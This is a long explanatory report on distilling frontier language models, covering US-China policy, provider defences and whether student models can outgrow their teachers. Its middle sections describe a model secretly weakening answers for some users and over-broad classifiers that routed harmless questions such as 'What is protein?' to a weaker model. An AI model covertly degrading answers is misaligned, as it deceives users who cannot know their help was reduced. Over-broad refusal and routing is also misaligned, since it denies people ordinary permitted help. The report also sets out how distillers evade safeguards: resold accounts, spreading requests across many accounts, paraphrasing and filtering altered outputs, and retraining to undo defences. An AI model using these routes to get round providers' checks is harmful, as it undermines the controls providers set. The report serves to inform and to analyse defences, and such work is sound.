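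The bill's text partly answers them. It excludes training that the provider permits and describes authorised training as a legitimate research method. But this leaves the provider to decide what is legitimate. The bill covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, so a European university that fine-tuned a model on an American model's answers could come under it if the terms prohibited such training. The government would be unlikely to sanction a university, but the possibility could discourage harmless research. Limiting the bill to cases involving fraud would remove most of this risk and still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes.

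A domestic ban like the one Tiwari proposes would affect small American firms more than large ones. Large developers can pay experts to write training examples or distil their own bigger models. A start-up can do neither as easily, and a teacher model's answers can cost a small fraction of what experts charge. The effect would depend on how narrowly Congress defined replicating a competitor's model.

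### China's position and the risk of retaliation

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Americans warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

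That offer is worth little as long as American law doesn't clearly treat distillation as theft. Beijing can point out that a model's answers have no copyright and that no American court has found them to be trade secrets. An agreement about fake accounts and proxy networks would avoid this problem, because both governments could condemn them without deciding who owns the answers.

China has also promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses the allegations to hold back China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. Just Security expects restrictions on critical minerals to be the most damaging response, because American manufacturers need heavy rare earths and the United States has little capacity to process them. Beijing could do little to American AI companies directly, since they have limited business in China.

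## How do providers try to prevent distillation, and does it work?

Providers try to keep distillers out, detect those who get in, and make the text they collect less useful for training. These defences have probably made Claude considerably harder to distil since the summer of 2026. But they can't stop distillation altogether, because text that is useful to honest customers is also useful for training a student model, and distillers who find one provider too difficult can switch to another.

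### Identity checks, bans and shared intelligence

Anthropic's ban on access from China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February, Anthropic said laboratories get around the ban through commercial services that resell access. Anthropic then sees the reseller's accounts but not the laboratory using them.

Identity checks make it harder to open such accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and the American agencies recommend that all providers strengthen their checks. These checks should work best against an operator who invents thousands of customers, and less well against a reseller who pays real people to lend their names. They may also put off honest customers.

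Bans have to come quickly to be useful. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others took their place within hours. Anthropic now sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic reported that Moonshot averaged 250,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would yield about 21,000 in two hours. That is a tiny part of what Moonshot allegedly collected over three months, but about 20 times the number of examples that the s1 project trained on.

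A network banned by one provider can keep using another until that provider detects it too. The agencies therefore want companies to share network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, so that they can recognise a campaign that each might otherwise see as an isolated incident. But the companies are competitors, and antitrust and privacy law restrict what they can tell each other. Operators can also change their network addresses and payment cards.

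### Detection and its mistakes

Providers look for coordinated traffic by combining evidence from many accounts. Anthropic says it noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic. This suggested that DeepSeek was spreading requests across accounts to collect answers faster and avoid detection. According to Help Net Security, the agencies also tell providers to watch for sudden changes in identifying metadata and for unusual ratios of subscription to API use.

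Providers also run classifiers, separate AI models that judge whether a request is an attempt at distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Anthropic's current classifier as having two stages. In such systems, a model that needs little compute usually screens all the traffic, and one that needs more examines whatever the first flags.

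Anthropic reports a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even a rate that low can affect many honest customers, because they send most of the requests. Suppose distillers send 10,000 of a provider's 10 million daily requests. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those flags 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,990,000, it flags 9,990 requests from honest customers, more than half of the total flagged.

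A provider can reduce such mistakes by waiting for several flagged requests before it bans an account. But this won't protect everyone, because the classifier wrongly flags some users repeatedly. A researcher who runs thousands of similar test questions through a model to measure its abilities may trigger it every day. Waiting also helps distillers who spread their requests thinly, as Moonshot allegedly did.

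### Hidden reasoning and the "preserved thinking" rule

Providers that hide reasoning traces, or show only a summary, still have to let an agent use its earlier reasoning during a long task. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's program can't read but sends back with the next request. Outsiders have nevertheless obtained hidden reasoning from commercial models.

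Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that makes this harder. When a customer's program sends back a thinking block, the API returns an error if anything before the block has changed, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and the earlier messages. On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it.

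| Model | API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Older API accounts | Blocks tied to one account or linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rule applies | Rule applies | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Rule applies | Exempt | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Rule applies | Exempt | Not listed |

The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic began with new accounts because it found the most abuse there. But on the four models where older accounts are exempt, a distiller who controls or buys an old account can avoid the rule.

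The new rule also causes problems for honest developers. If a program that runs an agent for hours shortens the early messages to save space, or inserts a reminder halfway through, its next request fails. The developer can tell the API to drop the affected thinking blocks, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for. Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools during a session. People who use the Claude app or Claude Code don't have to change anything.

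Even if a provider hid its model's reasoning perfectly, customers would still receive finished programs, proofs and records of tool use, which can be good training data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that what providers leave visible can be enough to train a small student model about as well as the full reasoning does, if the student then goes through reinforcement learning. They doubt that removing more information would solve this. A mathematician who wants a proof and a distiller who collects proofs may send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the answer worse for both.

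### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can alter text instead of withholding it, so that students learn less from it. *DistillGuard* (2026), which classifies such defences, tests a simple version in which a second model paraphrases each answer before the customer receives it. The paraphrasing is meant to give the student a noisier version of the teacher's habits to learn from.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a more targeted method, which changes the teacher's choice of tokens while it writes. The provider doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It calculates once how to change the proxy's weights to increase its error on a test, such as a set of mathematics problems. Call that direction g. The provider then keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one that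 it has moved slightly along g, which is therefore a little worse at mathematics. For every possible next token v, it compares them:

Δ(v) = [ln p(v; θ + εg) − ln p(v; θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the proxy's weights, ε is a very small number, and p is the probability that each copy gives the token. Δ is positive if the worse copy finds the token more probable. For small training steps, this number is proportional to the increase in the proxy's error that would result from training it on that token. The teacher then samples from adjusted probabilities:

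q(v) = exp[ln pₜ(v)/τ + λΔ(v)] / Z

In this formula, pₜ is the teacher's original probability, τ is the sampling temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is −0.5 for the more probable word and +0.5 for the other, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually writes the word that is worse for a student. A word that made no sense in context, with a probability of 0.0001, would remain very unlikely even with a λΔ of +0.5.

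Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling using a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion weights as the teacher, a smaller Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The defence harmed the student even though the student and proxy came from different model families. Simply making the teacher's word choice more random also brought a student below its accuracy before training, but only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 per cent. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still got 70 per cent of answers right.

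That is a large improvement on randomness, but accuracy doesn't capture all the damage to the text. At a weak setting, where the teacher got 82.0 per cent right, an otherwise sensible solution about a girl saving for a wallet called her "Stingy Betty". At 70.8 per cent accuracy, a solution about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated several times and an apology that the model had been designed for something else, but still reached the correct answer. At 28.4 per cent, most of the reasoning was gibberish.

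*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports the same problem, including reasoning that switched to another language after an English question. The paper argues that researchers should therefore test whether the reasoning is still readable, as well as whether the final answer is correct. Unreadable reasoning matters less if customers never see it, but a provider that hides its reasoning also has less need of this defence. A provider that applied the defence to the visible answer would be selling worse text to every customer.

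### What survives a distiller who adapts

Researchers usually test such defences against a distiller who trains on everything the teacher returns. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that a realistic distiller would filter the data or give some examples more weight, and that defences need to be tested against that response. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can work under one set of assumptions about the distiller and fail under another, so tests that don't state their assumptions tend to overestimate how well the defence works.

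Some defences that alter the teacher's text still work after simple paraphrasing. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the teacher's reasoning. When a distiller paraphrased the rewritten traces, the student did even worse, because paraphrasing further damaged the traces' structure. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that a defence that mixes writing styles also withstood a paraphrasing program. But that program was built on a language model from 2020, and a laboratory that can train a near-frontier model has much better tools for rewriting text.

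A distiller can also discard bad examples. The developer in the Python example already runs unit tests on every answer and drops the failures, which would remove any program the provider had deliberately broken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make alterations harder to notice by changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning. Distillers can't filter out alterations they don't notice, but they may still be able to remove the effects through training.

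Javaheri and colleagues tested this by giving students reinforcement learning after distillation, as DeepSeek and other developers do. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent relative to its normal level. The defence worked straight after distillation, when the students performed worse than one that had learned from normal text. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with the student that learned from normal text. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so even the altered text had helped them.

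The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher had become nearly useless. The researchers consider even a 10 per cent loss of accuracy too high for a commercial product.

They argue that learning from a teacher widens the range of problems the student can solve at least occasionally, even if the student also picks up bad habits, and that reinforcement learning then makes the successes more frequent. Later training can therefore repair the damage from a defence that only makes the student less reliable.

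This is a serious problem for output-altering defences, although the experiment was small, with a student of 0.5 billion weights and a teacher of 1.5 billion. All the tests were in mathematics, where verifiers are easy to build. Altered answers might do more lasting harm in subjects such as legal writing, where a distiller cannot reliably score the student's attempts.

### Watermarks that students inherit

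A watermark may help to prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key to put half of the vocabulary on a list at each position, and makes the teacher choose words from that list slightly more often, which readers don't notice. A student trained on the text can pick up the same preference, and Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that the watermark can then be detected in the student.

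To test a suspected student, the provider has it write n tokens and counts how many, s, are on the secret lists. If there is no watermark, about half should be, and the excess in standard deviations is

z = (s − n/2) / √(n/4)

With 5,200 listed tokens out of 10,000, the z-score is 4. Chance alone would produce a result that high about once in 30,000 tests. A provider can therefore detect a preference of 52 per cent instead of 50 if it can collect enough text.

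Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in generated text often disappear when someone rephrases it. But the trace-rewriting paper reports that its own watermark became easier to detect after paraphrasing, probably because the watermark is an association between ideas, which a paraphrase preserves, rather than a set of particular words. The paper's tests don't show whether such a watermark would survive extended reinforcement learning.

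The accusations against Chinese laboratories mostly lack evidence that the laboratories trained on a provider's outputs. A reliable watermark would supply that evidence, but it would not show whether a laboratory collected the outputs itself, bought them or found them on the web.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to weaken its model for some users without telling them, but gave up the secrecy within two days. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to Opus.

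Anthropic's announcement didn't mention a fourth safeguard, which applied to people building advanced language models. It covered requests for help with pretraining or AI chip design, for example. In the long technical document that accompanied the release, Anthropic said that Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without users being able to tell. Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or adding a small set of extra weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

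The safeguard against distillation was therefore visible, and the hidden one restricted a different way of using Claude to build a rival. There is an argument for secrecy in both cases, because an attacker who sees a refusal learns which requests trigger the safeguard and can keep rewording them until one gets through. It is much harder for an attacker to tell whether an answer is slightly worse than it could have been.

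Researchers objected that this was equally true for honest users. An engineer who got a bad answer couldn't know whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered, and nobody could report a false positive they couldn't see. The visible classifiers produced many false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model. Critics also feared that academics could no longer benchmark Fable or use it for public-interest research.

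Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and thought the measure had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model to develop new ones. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using the model for that purpose and let everyone else have access.

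Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible. Willison reports that the company told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." It now also sent flagged requests about building language models to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. But the restriction stayed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026).

Three months later, in a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended something similar to all American providers. They suggested switching suspected distillers to less capable models and altering the answers given to confirmed ones, in both cases without notice. Their other suggestions include limiting the depth of the reasoning and making the style inconsistent.

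The agencies' version is easier to defend than Anthropic's, because it depends on evidence about a particular customer and not on the subject of a request. The agencies also say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes. But the advice still relies on identifying distillers correctly. A wrongly suspected customer might build a product on bad answers and never find out why it fails, whereas a customer whose account is closed can at least complain. Resellers make distillers harder to identify, because they mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary programmers.

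### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99 per cent reduction

The strongest claim of success comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99 per cent. It attributes this to its limits on moving reasoning between accounts, its classifiers, and faster action against networks of accounts.

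Anthropic measured this reduction itself, and no independent auditor has checked it. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the reduction would look larger than it is if distillers have learned to avoid detection. The figure covers reasoning tokens but not finished answers, programs or records of tool use. Still, a fall this large is probably real. Anonymous sources have since told reporters that Chinese laboratories find Claude harder to use and that the safeguards contributed to the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

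What remains may still be useful to a distiller. The same reduction would leave between 230,000 and 2.3 million of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July. The upper figure is more than twice the size of Lambert's million-example fine-tuning set. With only 230,000 exchanges, a laboratory would have to choose its questions much more carefully and would probably have few to spare for experiments.

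The defences also raise the distiller's costs. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to KultureGeek. If every attempt costs c dollars and the provider blocks a share b of them, each usable answer costs

c / (1 − b)

At the 12 cents per exchange estimated earlier, each answer would cost $1.20 if Anthropic blocked 90 per cent of attempts and $12 if it blocked 99 per cent. A million answers would cost $1.2 million or $12 million instead of $120,000. These are upper estimates, because Anthropic doesn't charge for every blocked request, and those it does charge for cost less because they produce no long answer. A large laboratory could easily afford $1.2 million, but at $12 million it might prefer to hire experts for some of the work.

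Anthropic has also given up revenue to prevent distillation. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion would have brought in between $4 million and $20 million, before discounts.

The evidence on whether Fable 5's safeguards work is mixed. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in June that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use the model to speed up their own work, and Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills. But if the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable for Kimi K3, the safeguards did not fully prevent distillation.

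### Why the least protected provider matters most

Distillers seem to have responded to Anthropic's defences partly by switching to other providers' models. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI, whose API defences they considered looser. The companies hadn't confirmed this, and nobody has published logs or training data to support it. But the account fits the later Reuters report that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's also became harder to use.

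A distiller doesn't need a particular company's answers, only answers from a teacher that is good enough. Its cost is therefore the lowest price among all such teachers:

cost to the distiller = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the costs of a usable answer from each provider, including blocked attempts and replacement accounts. Suppose an answer costs 12 cents from one provider and 15 cents from another with an equally good model. If the cheaper provider's defences raise its cost per answer tenfold, to $1.20, the distiller switches and pays 15 cents, only a quarter more than before.

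This gives each provider less reason to invest in defences. A company that tightens them loses revenue and annoys honest customers, while the distillers take their money to a competitor. Its own model is better protected, but the student model may still turn out nearly as strong. Anthropic says that prevention requires cooperation across the industry, including the cloud platforms that sell access to models.

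The rule is weaker where one model is clearly ahead. If only Fable can complete a certain kind of cyber operation, Anthropic's defences alone determine how easily a distiller can get demonstrations of that skill. Switching teachers also takes time, because the developer has to test the new teacher and adapt its training data. And if every leading provider tightened its defences, distillers would have to rely on the best open-weight models, which anyone can query without limit.

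Distillers will get some text whatever providers do to their accounts, because they can buy transcripts of other people's legitimate conversations. A classifier has nothing to detect in these conversations, because the customer really wanted a program repaired or a contract explained, and may have decided to sell the transcript only months later. Tying thinking blocks to the original account keeps the hidden reasoning from the buyer, but the buyer still gets the questions, the answers and the record of every tool the model used.

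## Can a student surpass a teacher that no longer improves?

A student can surpass a fixed teacher. Training can average out the teacher's random mistakes, but to get further, the student needs something that the teacher's answers don't contain, such as test results, a second teacher's knowledge, or abilities from its own pretraining. This extra information is easy to get in mathematics and programming, where some students have already beaten their teachers on benchmarks. It is much harder to get in fields where only an expert can check an answer.

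### What perfect imitation inherits

The case for a ceiling is that a perfect copy of the teacher makes all the teacher's mistakes. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, express this with three quantities. Let t be the teacher's output, s the student's and t₀ the correct one, and let E be the average over all inputs:

imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

true error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²]

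teacher's error = ½ E[(t₀ − t)²]

Training reduces the imitation error, but users care about the true error. For any teacher and student,

true error − imitation error = teacher's error + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, s equals t, so the imitation error and the last term are both zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's.

Suppose the correct output is 10 and the teacher gives 8. Measured as half the squared difference, the teacher's error is 2. A student that gives 9 has a true error of 0.5 and one that gives 7 has a true error of 4.5, but both have an imitation error of 0.5. Imitation training favors an output of 8 over either, because that reduces the imitation error to zero. A student can therefore beat its teacher only by departing from it in the right direction, which imitation training does not reward.

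Hara and Hino then study a teacher whose network cannot represent a factor that partly determines the correct output. They prove that making this factor stronger raises the student's true error but leaves the imitation error unchanged throughout training, so a developer who watched only the imitation error would not notice. Using a larger student would help if the original were too small to copy the teacher well, but it would not fix this problem.

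The proof covers small networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models, but its distinction between structural and random errors matters for language models too. If a teacher misunderstands a legal rule, it may give the same wrong advice every time, and more samples will repeat the error. However, Hara and Hino review earlier studies in which students trained at a suitable learning rate could get closer to the truth than their imperfect teachers.

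### Averaging out random mistakes

The clearest demonstration that a model can outperform the people it imitates comes from chess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data contained only games by players below a certain rating, with no information about how good a move was except the result of the game.

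The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but only at a temperature close to zero, where the software almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the right move and the others split evenly between four blunders. A model that reproduces those proportions plays the right move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it in effect takes a vote among the players and plays the right move almost every time, because no single blunder is as popular. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that merely reproduces the average of its sources can't beat the best of them.

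The vote works only if people make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and the researchers found less variety in that group's moves. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players. They also say their result is "just denoising of errors", not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

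The same method works with a single teacher whose mistakes are random. If the teacher picks the right one of two possible answers 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a student could learn to give that majority answer in a single attempt. If the teacher is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, so voting makes the answers worse. Where voting helps, the student beats the teacher's ordinary answers but not the best that people can get from the teacher, because anyone with access to it can take the same vote.

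### Several teachers with different strengths

A distiller that can query Claude, GPT and Gemini need not copy the weaknesses of any one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so the student model could not already know the facts. When 100 experts each got only 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors, the student got more than 80 per cent right.

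In a second experiment, each expert specialised in certain topics and knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts overall. With enough experts, the student's accuracy was nearly perfect, provided that the experts wrote more often about what they knew. For two teachers a and b, the researchers show that the student can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the quality of each teacher's answers to a question, and gₐ and g_b are each teacher's share of the training examples on that question. The better teacher must, on the whole, supply more of the examples.

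A distiller can arrange this by testing the teachers first. Suppose one teacher scores 80 per cent on programming and 50 per cent on law, and another has the opposite scores, so each averages 65 per cent. A student that learned programming from the first and law from the second could average 80 per cent, though it would only have matched the better teacher on each subject.

A student can get somewhat further by combining knowledge from different experts. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that no single expert could answer because each required two facts from different specialists. A student with 1 billion weights answered 34 per cent correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. This helps with questions that cross disciplines, but the training data already contained all the necessary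 facts. The researchers say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Keeping only the answers that pass a test

Rejection sampling can produce excellent training data from a mediocre teacher by keeping only the answers that pass a check. Suppose a teacher solves each of 10,000 programming problems 30 per cent of the time, and the developer requests eight answers to each. The chance that at least one of the eight is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent. Of the 80,000 answers, about 24,000 pass the unit tests, and they cover about 9,400 problems. The student trains only on these correct programs, which the teacher wrote but the tests identified. If it learns the patterns in them well, it may solve similar problems at the first attempt much more often than the teacher does.

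A teacher that averages 30 per cent might solve half the problems 60 per cent of the time and never solve the others. Eight attempts at each problem would then cover only half of them, and 800 would cover no more. Weak tests also let errors into the training set. If they wrongly accept 5 per cent of the faulty programs, 2,800 of those get in, and about one example in ten is wrong.

Some recent students have beaten larger teachers in experiments that went beyond plain imitation. *Dr. OPD* (2026) describes a form of on-policy distillation in which the student's own success or failure determines which of the teacher's signals it follows more closely. A student with 1.7 billion weights trained this way outperformed its 4-billion-weight teacher, while the same student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation stayed well behind the teacher. In another test, one student beat its teacher on all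 five benchmarks, though the teacher was the same size and had gone through more reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports a similar result with another variant of on-policy distillation. An 8-billion-weight student averaged 76.1 per cent on six tasks, while its 30-billion-weight Qwen teacher averaged 73.8. Two other forms of on-policy distillation left the same student below the teacher. However, this teacher uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so the student needed less storage but not less computation. A 2.3-point lead on benchmarks, several of them mathematics competitions, is also far from surpassing a frontier model at most kinds of work.

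### A student that starts out stronger

A teacher can also be weaker than its student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples and fine-tuned a much larger one on the labels, including the wrong ones. They measured the result as

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's potential score − teacher's score)

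where the potential score is what the larger model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and its potential is 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

The larger models consistently outperformed their teachers. When the researchers also trained the student to favour its own confident answers over the teacher's labels, a GPT-4 model taught by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This is probably because the larger model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels mainly indicated which task to perform. It could recognise the pattern behind the correct labels and ignore many of the mistakes.

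But the student still fell short of its potential, and it did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. A strong student can also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes if they are regular enough to predict. Most importantly, the extra ability came from the student's pretraining. A developer can surpass a fixed teacher this way only if it can obtain a better base model, which requires the computing power that distillation was supposed to save.

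### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

After distillation, a developer can train the student without the teacher, using reinforcement learning against a verifier, so the student no longer learns to copy the teacher's mistakes. How far the student can improve depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably, and researchers disagree about this.

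Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they can already solve, rather than able to solve new ones. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

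In one training run, the model's first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems to check whether the correct answers were just guesses. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems.

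The researchers found the same pattern in a programming model whose developers had applied reinforcement learning to R1's 14-billion-weight student. By contrast, R1's 7-billion-weight student, which was trained by distillation, solved more problems than its base model whether it had few attempts or many. On this account, distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve, and later reinforcement learning makes it more reliable within that range.

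Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the totals hide real gains. During reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers attribute these losses to excessive training on problems the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

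A new ability is hard to distinguish from a very rare one. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so some of the newly solved problems may already have been within the base model's reach. Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and it then solved more problems from the harder benchmarks within 256 attempts than the base model did. The training penalised wrong answers, which left more probability for answers the model had rarely tried. All of these results are on mathematics, with a single training set.

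The more common method only compares attempts at the same problem, so the student learns nothing when all of them fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this with a small amount of distillation. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the student needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve, and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and then applied reinforcement learning.

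Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this combination raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new solutions initially came from a teacher, so the result is better evidence that students can catch up with a teacher than that they can surpass one.

Other work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can erase rare correct solutions. It recommends treating three goals separately: preserving old solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, reinforcement learning changes what a model writes but not how it represents reasoning errors internally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*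 (2026), a survey, argues that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

The distinction between ability and reliability matters less on long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on problems a model can already solve can therefore let it solve ones it previously could not. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 40-step task about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. A user would reasonably call this a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at familiar steps.

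A student can therefore surpass its teacher even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. Distillation gives the student many of the teacher's solutions, including some that the teacher finds only occasionally. Reinforcement learning can then train the student to find them nearly every time. The student would still be limited to problems that it could solve in many attempts after distillation, but that range can be much wider than what the teacher solves in one attempt.

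### Learning from repeated search

A fixed model can also produce better answers when it uses more computation on each. It can make hundreds of attempts, test them and keep the best, or explore several approaches and abandon the failures. A developer can then train the student to give the final answer directly, and use the improved student for the next round of search.

DeepMind's Go programs became stronger than any human in this way. The program looked ahead through many possible continuations before choosing a move, and its network then learned to predict that choice without looking so far ahead. Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine the winner and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. To use the same method, a language model needs new problems of the right difficulty and a reliable way to check each answer.

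Chen and colleagues' results indicate roughly how much there is to gain. Their base model solved 28.5 per cent of a set of olympiad problems at the first attempt and 78.5 per cent within 256 attempts. A common form of reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt score to 39.6 per cent, closing only about a fifth of the 50-point gap.

Suppose each round of search and retraining captures a fifth of what remains, and the range of solvable problems stays the same. After n rounds, the first-attempt score is

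aₙ = c − (c − a₀) · 0.8ⁿ

where a₀ is the starting score and c is the share of problems that search can solve. With the figures above, the score reaches about 62 per cent after five rounds and approaches 78.5 per cent, but never exceeds it. For progress to continue, the improved student must also find solutions that the earlier one couldn't, which would raise c. Better step-by-step reliability could do that, since it brings longer solutions within reach. But the same experiment found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered c, and even the researchers' improved method only kept it at 78.5 per cent on these problems.

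Search also becomes expensive quickly. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to solve it once, so a problem it solves a tenth as often costs ten times as much. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, 256 answers of 10,000 tokens each cost about $51 in total. A developer could afford that for thousands of problems but not for millions, although searching with its own student or an open-weight model may be much cheaper.

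*DeepSeek-R1* describes distillation as economical and effective, but similarly concludes that going beyond the present limits may still require "more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". Both can be done without a better teacher, though they need a great deal of computing power.

### Where nobody can check the answer cheaply

Most of these ways to surpass the teacher depend on a verifier. In mathematics and programming, the verifier can be a known answer, a unit test or software that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. A student can practise on millions of tasks checked this way without anyone reading its work.

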